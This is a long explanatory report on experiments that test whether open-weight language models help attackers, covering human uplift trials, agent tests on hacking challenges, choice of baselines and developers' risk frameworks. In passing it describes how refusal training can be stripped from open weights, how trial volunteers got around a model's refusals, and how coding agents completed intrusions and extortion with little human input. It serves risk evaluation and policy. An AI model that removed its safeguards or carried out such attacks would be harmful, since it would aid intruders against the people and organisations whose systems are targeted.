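# Controlled experiments on open language models assisting cyberattacks

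## What is being tested when an open model is said to help an attacker?

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. Since the Llama 2 generation of 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether such models help people or automated programs attack computer systems by finding flaws in software, exploiting them, or writing malicious code or deceptive messages. The results are hard to compare at first sight because a claim that a model "helps" may rest on a trial with human volunteers, a program working alone in a simulated network, or a test of whether the code it generated worked.

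### Open and closed weights

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a chat website or a programming interface. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models released with their training data and code. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 fall in between, because their developers released the weights but not the training data or code. "Open-weight" therefore describes them better than the common label "open source". The difference matters little here, since an attacker needs only the weights.

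Publishing a model's weights has several benefits, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, pay only for computing power, and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Some models are also small enough for modest hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of its two open-weight models runs on a system with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Running or retraining the biggest open-weight models takes far more memory.

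A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how people use every copy. It loses the ability to log all requests, run classifiers (separate programs that flag or block harmful requests and replies), limit how fast anyone uses the model, ban accounts, fix a weakness for every user at once, or take the model offline. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies already on private disks. The remaining safeguards are inside the weights: gaps left by material that the developer kept out of the training data, and refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. A model altered in this way is a safety-stripped model, which its distributors usually call "uncensored". In *Open Technical Problems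 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved technical problems in this area and report little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model can sometimes override its safeguards too, through the developer's own retraining service. Some of the paper's authors work for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree, except that a developer can close such a gap on its own servers but cannot recall a published model file.

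### An invented intrusion

Suppose an intruder wants the customer contracts of a freight company with sixty employees. The intruder starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information such as who works in accounts, who the suppliers are, and which software the company exposes to the internet.

The attacker next needs access, and there are two common ways to get it. One is phishing, a message that tricks its recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Here it might be an invoice that seems to come from a real supplier. The other is to use a vulnerability, a weakness in a program. This requires an exploit, which is code or input that uses the weakness to make the system do what it should not. If the vulnerability is publicly known but the freight company has not yet installed the fix, it is called a one-day vulnerability. If nobody who could fix it knows that it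 exists, it is a zero-day vulnerability. NIST's *zero day attack*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, likewise defines the attack by the vulnerability being unknown. An attacker can work from the public description of a one-day, but someone has to discover a zero-day first, which can take an expert months.

The intruder is now inside a clerk's computer and installs malware to keep access after a restart. BSI's *Glossary of cyber security terms* defines malware as software intended to infiltrate and damage or disable computers, but security researchers also use the word for programs that only spy or wait. The clerk's account cannot open the contracts, so the intruder has to gain administrator rights, a step called privilege escalation, and then move from the clerk's machine to the server that holds the contracts. The last step, copying the contracts out of the network, may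 be the shortest.

Security specialists have standard frameworks for describing this sequence. The Cyberattack Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. The *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, sorts attackers' known techniques under 14 goals, from reconnaissance to impact. Avoiding detection has the most techniques, with 47, while exfiltration, the theft of data, has nine.

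The steps of an attack depend on one another. A model may write a flawless supplier invoice, but the freight company's contracts are still safe if the intruder gets stuck at the clerk's account. Help with a step that was already easy also changes little. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, written for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, skill or money. They argue that the main danger of AI is that it could reduce the time, skill or money those stages require.

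### Advice and action

A model can be used in such an intrusion in two ways. As a chatbot, it advises a person, who decides what to ask, judges the answers and carries out the intrusion. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, and many of their examples involve people using AI this way to research a published flaw, polish a fraudulent business email or look up an administrator's command.

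An agent is a language model in a program that lets it run commands, see the results and continue on its own. The person sets a goal and may do little else. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly criminals and spies began using agents. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. By November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

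Both cases became public through investigations by Anthropic, which develops closed models. A company that hosts a model can search its own records, but when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, the developer has no records to search. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, also expects investigators to have trouble tracing an attack to a particular model. A shortage of documented attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few occur, which is a reason to take experiments on these models seriously.

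A chatbot's usefulness depends on its user, while an agent's depends on the program that runs it, including which tools it offers, how many attempts it allows and how long it lets the model run. An agent's test result therefore reflects that program as well as the model. AISI gives an agent five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and up to 100 million tokens for one run at a simulated network. Evaluators call this effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

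### Three kinds of experiment

In a trial with people, researchers set volunteers a hacking task and give some of them the model. They measure uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with the model than with a stated baseline, such as a search engine and public hacking tools. This is the only design that tests whether someone knows what to ask, notices a wrong answer, and can carry out a right one. Such trials are slow and expensive, so the groups tend to be small, and developers may have released a better model before the results appear. Volunteers are also not criminals, and their skill matters a great deal. A model that helps a novice may be of little use to an expert, or only an expert may be able to use it. Jackson and colleagues complain that AI companies' danger thresholds often don't specify whether they refer to novices or experts.

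In tests of agents, the model works without a person. The simplest is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps that depend on one another, as it did at the freight company. AISI uses both. It compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 of its 96 short tasks, which are graded by the human experience they require. The easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight are for specialists with at least ten years of experience. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

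These tests can be repeated and graded with little effort, but their scores are easy to misread. When Rodriguez and colleagues ran an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, it solved 11, or 22 percent. It solved four of the eight easy challenges and one of the twelve hard ones, so a different mix would have produced a very different score. A success shows that a model can complete a task at least once, while a failure shows only that it did not do so with the tools and budget it was given. AISI adds that when an agent stalls halfway through a range, evaluators cannot tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

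The larger gap is that AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent there has no need to avoid detection. MITRE's matrix lists 47 techniques for avoiding detection, so the test leaves out much of a real intruder's work. Bengio and colleagues add a narrower warning that good results on tests that give a model a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

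The third approach is to examine what a model produces. Researchers ask for a piece of code, a report of a software flaw or a phishing message, and then run the code, check the report against the software, or find out how people respond to the message. This isolates one stage of an attack and makes it easy to compare many models, but it provides the least evidence about consequences. Code that runs on a researcher's machine may fail on a defended one, and a correct bug report doesn't help a reader who cannot turn it into an exploit. Quizzes are the most limited version of this approach. De Gregorio reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge from MITRE, and takes this as evidence of knowledge that attackers could readily apply. That conclusion seems too quick, because picking the right answer from a list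 is much easier than getting into the freight company's server.

### Willingness and ability

A model can score low because it cannot do the task or because it declines to. "Willingness" here means how often a model complies with harmful requests, and implies nothing about intentions. For example, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss a set of long-form questions on biological threats. The released version scored 0.0 because it refused, so the score measured only its refusal training. After they retrained the model to comply and to do better at biology, it exceeded the human expert baseline on the same questions.

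Evaluators therefore try to measure capability and willingness separately. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) treats a model's security knowledge and its willingness to use that knowledge in attacks as separate things to test. The two can be hard to tell apart in a single reply. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) has a category for replies in which a model says it lacks the means to perform an action but explains how someone could. It counts these as limits of capability, not refusals, although some replies contain both. A model may also agree to everything but produce code that does not work.

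To measure ability alone, developers use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they train to comply with all kinds of requests. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss that refused almost no harmful requests and did as well as the original model on a general test of scientific knowledge. They treated extra training in hacking or biology as a further step, because removing refusals and adding skill have different effects.

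For a closed model, the helpful-only version stays inside the company. OpenAI used the helpful-only version of its closed model o3 to approximate the most that an attacker might extract by tricking the public version. A skilled outsider can build the equivalent from an open-weight model, so refusal rates, which developers have often reported when releasing such models, are a poor guide to the danger. Wallace and colleagues object that these rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker need not use. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. Refusal rates do describe what happens to people who use the model as released, but Tse and colleagues also note that once one capable team has removed the safeguards and posted the result, those people can download that version without doing any retraining themselves.

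## What should the model's help be compared with?

Whether an open-weight model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Someone who breaks into a test machine on a model's advice might have managed it with a search engine and a free afternoon. Uplift is the difference between the two chances of success:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the baseline})$$

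Both probabilities refer to the same attacker, task and time limit, and changing any of these can change the result. A professional who succeeds nine times in ten without help can gain at most ten percentage points. A novice with only an hour may fail with or without the model, and so show no uplift. The attacker should keep the same search engine and tools when given the model, since a real attacker would.

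In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies and found that they vary widely in detail. Magic, an American AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions. The choice of attacker affects even the scoring of automated tests. Evaluators who count a success in any of 100 attempts assume an attacker with more time and money than those who allow five.

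The difference in an attacker's chance of success should be given in percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why with the example that a 5 percent rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in fatal shark attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles an attacker's chance from 1 to 2 percent adds one point, while one that raises it from 30 to 45 percent adds fifteen.

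### Marginal risk

Much of the debate about baselines goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models bring to society compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on how many people attack, how much damage they do and how defenders respond. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

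The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they judged six of the studies incomplete. Neither the study of cyberattacks nor the one of targeted phishing gave evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had made anyone less safe.

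Kapoor and colleagues then assessed one cyber threat themselves, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They have also had Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's defences by attacking it. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. They doubted that keeping models closed would help much, because defenders also look for flaws and a provider would struggle to tell them from attackers.

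This judgement, from February 2024, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Later models have made the second assumption less plausible. The judgement also applies only to finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues say that malware needs its own analysis and that researchers too often lump different cyber threats together.

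### Five possible baselines

The simplest baseline is no help at all. Comparing against it shows whether a model can get someone through a task they could not do alone, but the measured benefit includes everything they would have found with a search engine. Since almost no attacker works without outside help, the result is best read as an upper limit on how much the model adds.

A comparison with web search shows whether the model adds anything to public information, for example by finding the relevant page or explaining an error message. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a Berkeley group, describes this as the usual comparison in trials with people. Meta made this comparison for Llama 3. Search engines now often show AI-written answers above their results, so researchers who want a baseline without AI have to keep volunteers from seeing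 those answers.

A baseline of search plus public tools is closer to what an ordinary attacker has. The tools include scanners that check machines for known weaknesses, exploit frameworks such as Metasploit, and published exploits for known flaws. This baseline shows what AI adds to existing practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach in its statistical models of attacks. It estimates the risk in each scenario first with no significant use of AI, then assuming that all the attackers make full use of it. The scenarios range from phishing by the least capable attackers to ransomware against small firms by more capable ones.

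Comparing a new model with existing open models shows what releasing it would change. This baseline most closely matches the developer's decision about whether to release the model, because nobody can withdraw the models that are already out.

Finally, evaluators can compare an open model with closed models as the public can use them, with their safeguards on. This shows what publishing the weights adds beyond offering a similar capability as a service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed service is safer, since its safeguards can fail too. Evaluators therefore need to test the safeguards as well as the models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models before releasing it.

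### The same model, measured three ways

In an invented example, novices have one day to break into a test machine. Ten percent succeed without help, and 20 percent succeed with search and public tools. Adding last year's open model raises the success rate to 26 percent, and replacing that model with a new open model raises it to 30 percent. The new model's uplift is therefore 20 points over no help, 10 points over search and tools, and 4 points over last year's model. A critic could truthfully say that the new model triples a novice's chances, and its developer could just as truthfully say that it adds 4 points.

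The open model's uplift over a closed model depends on the closed model's safeguards. Suppose that 20 percent of novices succeed with search and tools, 30 percent with the open model, and 35 percent with a better closed model that always answers. If the closed model's safeguards block four novices in five, who then fall back on search and tools, 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 20 = 23 percent succeed, and the open model's uplift is 7 points. If the safeguards block only one novice in five, 32 percent succeed and the open model's uplift is minus 2 points.

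The baseline also determines how large a trial has to be. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an uplift at the conventional 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 60 people per group if the uplift is 20 points, about 300 if it is 10 points and almost 2,000 if it is 4 points. A trial with a few dozen people would therefore usually find no significant uplift over last year's model, even if the uplift were real.

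### Small steps that add up

Now suppose that developers regard anything below 5 points as immaterial, and that each new open model adds 4 points to the one before.

| Open model | Novices who succeed | Uplift over previous open model | Uplift over search and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 26% | – | 6 points |
| New | 30% | 4 points | 10 points |
| Second release | 34% | 4 points | 14 points |
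| Third release | 38% | 4 points | 18 points |
| Fourth release | 42% | 4 points | 22 points |
| Fifth release | 46% | 4 points | 26 points |

When each new model is compared with those already available, every release can pass even though novices end up succeeding more than twice as often as they would with search and tools. Alaga and Chen (2025) describe this problem in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, and that when those baselines shift, absolute risk can rise undetected across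 the industry.

A fixed baseline would show the trend, but it gets harder to recreate over time because volunteers who have used chatbots for years may work differently without one than people did in 2023. Tracking scores on the same test over time is a cheaper substitute, as long as the test does not become too easy.

### What developers compare their models with

Two reports from 2026, one by Amazon and one by Reflection AI, show how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) assessed a closed model against existing public tools and research. They concluded that the model did not cross Amazon's critical threshold, which it would cross if it enabled a non-expert to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what those resources already allow.

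Their measurements don't quite match that definition. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, they compared Nova 2.0 Lite with Amazon's older models and found an improvement of up to 7.5 percent. They also tested it on Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic networks, first on its own, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally with a person assisting. In cloud security they found a marginal improvement, "within 10% of human baseline", but did not specify which tools the people in that baseline had used. The threshold also refers to a "non-expert", while the conclusion refers to "moderately skilled actors", a description that Amazon's underlying framework also uses and defines as people with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security. These two groups could get quite different amounts of help from the same model.

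Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with other open-weight models instead. It rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", meaning that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". The evidence comes from 50 unpublished challenges by the security firm Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. It did better than the other Western open models in the test and worse than the leading open models, the best two of which solved 31 challenges each.

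These results support the claim that Beam is in line with its competitors. They are much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a model in the middle of the field would get the same result however dangerous the field had become. Reflection AI also cites limited uplift over existing tools and the benefits of open release for defenders, but the 50 challenges do not measure either. The company's highest rating, "Critical", applies only if a model contributes decisively to a severe attack or a broad weakening of defences, and neither a released open model nor a poorly safeguarded frontier model could have made the same contribution. Each stronger release elsewhere therefore makes that rating harder to reach. In the invented example, with the same 5-point limit, the new open model would fail Amazon's comparison because it adds 10 points, but pass Reflection AI's because it adds only 4.

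Like Reflection AI, some other companies count other models in their baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy, which considers uplift over existing tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen companies referred to competitors' models in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly. The researchers counted Amazon because its "existing tools" might include other companies' models. If so, Amazon's baseline is closer to Reflection AI's than its wording suggests. Jackson and colleagues object more broadly that most such policies compare new models with earlier AI instead of with people or tools that don't use AI.

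A few companies have used more measurable comparisons. Jackson and colleagues point to Magic's threshold, which includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-day vulnerabilities, and to an early OpenAI draft that proposed a limit based on doubling an operator's productivity, a measure OpenAI later dropped. Time and cost are useful to measure alongside the success rate, especially for experts, who may succeed either way but finish much faster with a model.

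### Should earlier open models count?

The case for counting them is that attackers already have them. If the developer in the example withholds its new model, novices still have last year's, so its decision changes their success rate by 4 percentage points rather than 10 or 20. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which says that special safety policies are most valuable where a model offers more than existing tools do. Tse and colleagues also think that an open model adds minimal risk if it only copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They would require the most thorough testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. They concede that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically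 against such baselines.

Berkeley's *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but rejects using that comparison as the condition for releasing open weights. It calls this a "slippery slope" that could lead to exponential growth in total risk. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and objects to marginal risk as an institutional standard, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking.

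Comparing each model with the others available can also understate the responsibility their developers share. Suppose that three open models each have an independent 50 percent chance of breaking into a network. An attacker who tries all three succeeds 87.5 percent of the time, and one who tries only two succeeds 75 percent of the time. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that withholding its model would have reduced the risk by only 12.5 percentage points. Those three contributions add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the total 87.5. If the models tend to succeed against the same targets, each contribution looks smaller still. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the comparison includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

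Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably compare their models with competitors'. Companies already find it hard to measure their own models, and may rely on competitors' published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Even if two models are equally capable, a second release may add risk because it reaches more users or because attackers combine models with different strengths. They also note that the same reasoning would seem odd in aviation, where no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal accidents.

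The objections to using earlier models as the only baseline are strong, but they don't show that a developer should ignore those models. A 4-point uplift is relevant to whether one company's restraint would achieve anything. It isn't evidence that a 30 percent success rate is acceptable. That depends on the damage those attackers could do. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. In a trial with people, reporting both figures requires only one more group of volunteers, who get search and public tools but no model.

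### Different attackers have different alternatives

So far the example has assumed that every novice can use last year's open model, but some can't run it and others have never heard of it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study such differences, comparing sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, with opportunistic attackers and with defenders. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers may still steal it, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a comparable foreign release.

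Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of getting an adequate substitute. The probability that it still has none after *t* years is then *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If the model is worth *q* to a group that can use it, the expected capability that immediate release adds for that group at time *t* is

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, after one year, release adds 39 percent of the model's full value for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes, and if their rate is close to zero, release gives them almost the full value. A state agency that already has an equivalent model gains nothing from release.

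The ordering can reverse. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders. Commey chose all these rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. The assumption about opportunistic attackers also fits a model like Beam less well than a release ahead of every other open model, since anyone able to run Beam could probably run a stronger open model instead.

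Commey also compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each policy was sometimes best. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest quarter. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the best policy can depend heavily on misuse by the attackers with the fewest alternatives.

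A substitute must also work for the particular task. Commey notes that one model may replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion without human help. An evaluator who uses last year's open model as the baseline therefore has to check that it can do the task being tested and that the attackers being considered can use it.

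## Do people hack better with an open model beside them?

Researchers have rarely tested this directly. Meta ran the first sizeable trial in 2024 and found that Llama 3 gave its employees no significant help. In November 2026, a Chinese team reported that penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, did far better with a DeepSeek model whose weights are probably public. Trials between these two mostly used closed models and usually gave people a chatbot rather than an agent. That difference matters because an agent has since completed tasks that almost nobody could complete with a chatbot's advice.

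### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 62 Meta employees tried to break into practice machines with and without Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. Of 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible and 62 finished. The researchers classed 31 of them as experts because they had worked as professional hackers, entered practical hacking contests or earned hacking certificates. The other 31 were "novices" only by comparison, since they had technical backgrounds and, like all participants, had to know how to use a Linux terminal.

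Each participant attacked two machines for an hour each. In the first hour they had a search engine but no language model. In the second they also had an unmoderated version of Llama 3 in a chat window. The model had no connection to the attacking computer, so participants copied text back and forth. Both machines were among the easier ones on Hack The Box. Half of each group attacked them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

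Wan and colleagues divided an attack into four phases: identifying which services the target machine was running, finding a weakness, running a first command on the machine, and gaining administrator rights. Participants timed themselves, and the study's lead corrected their times using records of what they typed.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | +22% | −6% |
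| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Said the model reduced mental effort | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Neither group's p-value was close to that threshold. The novices' 22 percent gain was only seven phases among 31 people, from 32 without the model to 39 with it, out of a possible 124. No novice gained administrator rights in either hour.

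The time savings include only people who reached the same phase in both hours, which leaves out anyone who got further with the model than without it. Most novices felt that the model had helped them, but those who felt this most strongly had hardly saved more time than the others, and the correlations between measured savings and favourable answers were all below 0.2.

### The model always came second

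Everyone used Llama 3 in the second hour, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from everything else that had changed. Participants had just spent an hour attacking a similar machine, and anything they learned from it would make the model look better. They were also more tired, after a break of only five to ten minutes, and some may have been worried about missing their next meeting, which would make the model look worse. Swapping the machines doesn't correct for any of these effects, so the novices could have improved because of practice and the experts could have done worse because of fatigue.

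Giving half the participants the model first would have helped, although they might have used what they learned from it in the second hour. A separate group with only a search engine in both hours would have been better, because its improvement would have measured the effect of practice.

The chat window may also have slowed people down, which matters when the whole attack has to fit into an hour. In one exchange that Wan and colleagues published, the model took 37 seconds to answer a question about a printer's weaknesses. One participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers in case the observers wanted the complete text.

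Another weakness is that all the volunteers worked for the company releasing the model. Wan and colleagues didn't tell them which model they were using, which reduces the risk that loyalty affected the results, though Meta employees might well have guessed. A more serious problem is that full-time staff at a technology company are a poor stand-in for criminals, and probably for beginners. Someone who has never used a terminal might gain much more from the model's explanations, or might make no progress at all.

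In the main text, Wan and colleagues describe the uplift as negligible for both groups, but in the appendix they say they cannot tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix is right, because a statistically insignificant result from this design is compatible with either no uplift or substantial uplift.

### How large an effect could such a trial detect?

Suppose a trial has 30 people in each group, and 30 percent of those without the model succeed. Even a useless model would rarely produce exactly the same success rate, because one group will happen to include better hackers or have a luckier day. The standard error measures how much the difference between the groups typically varies by chance:

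$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the true success rate without the model, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the true rate with it, and *n* is the number of people in each group. If the model raises the success rate from 30 to 65 percent, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. A difference has to be roughly twice the standard error, or 24 points, to count as significant. With a true uplift of 35 points, the trial will find a significant difference about four times in five, the reliability researchers normally aim for.

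If the model raised the success rate from 30 to 45 percent, attackers would succeed one and a half times as often. That would be a serious change, but the trial would have less than a one in four chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 160 people per group to raise that chance to four in five.

This calculation doesn't match Meta's design exactly, because the same people took part in both hours and the researchers measured phases and times as well as final success. Comparing people with themselves can make a trial more sensitive, but Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups complete something and in its standard form treats them as separate people. The calculation should therefore give a fair idea of the scale. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was smaller than they wanted, because they were short of supervisors, volunteers and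 Hack The Box accounts.

### Trials with less skilled attackers

A much smaller, earlier experiment showed where beginners might get stuck. For *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) had four people play online hacking games for a week in June 2023. Three of them had never written code. For each level, they used either Google Search or the closed model GPT-3.5. The model helped the beginners produce working commands more quickly, but they were badly placed to notice when it had made something up. It also tended to refuse requests for general guidance on carrying out an attack, although the participants found ways around this. Four people are far too few to measure uplift, but both problems came up again in larger studies.

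In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found clearer signs of a benefit. A "script kiddie" is hackers' slang for an unskilled attacker who depends on other people's tools. The researchers tested 38 novices on eight hacking tasks, which experts had helped divide into steps. They compared participants who had code written by mid-2025 models with participants who had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.16 to 1.71 steps.

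That result is statistically significant, but its significance depends on how the attempts are combined. Che and colleagues also calculated an effect for each task and then averaged the eight. By that method, a randomly chosen participant with the code had a 59 percent chance of doing better than one without it, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. The interval ran from 46 to 72 percent, so by this analysis the model may not have helped at all. The researchers attribute the uncertainty to the small number of tasks, which is plausible because participants with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight.

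The American research organisation RAND ran a larger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 157 people hacking challenges and randomly chose half of the participants to be allowed to use AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. The models were all closed: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

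On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with more technical experience. Most of the uplift estimates across the three chains were insignificant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, without making them much better at the rest of the attack.

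Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they are hard to interpret because any weak participants who finish only with AI's help may lower the average speed of finishers in the AI group.

Even a trial of 157 people is small once they are divided by skill. Suppose half were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 30 percent of those without AI completed the easiest chain. The trial could then reliably detect an uplift only if AI raised that rate to about 60 percent or more. Detecting an 18-point uplift would take roughly 110 novices per group. The trial's best estimate is still 18 points, and it would be a mistake to treat it as zero just because it was not statistically significant.

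Refusals are another reason to be careful about applying this result to open models. Of the participants with AI, half had a request refused, and one in five had to follow up at least three times after a refusal. A safety-stripped open model would mostly avoid these refusals, so an equally capable one might have helped more.

### The same challenges, with an agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the volunteers (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. People in the original trial had eight hours for the harder challenges and almost never solved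 them. RAND published the original finding on 28 May 2026 and the re-test on 25 June.

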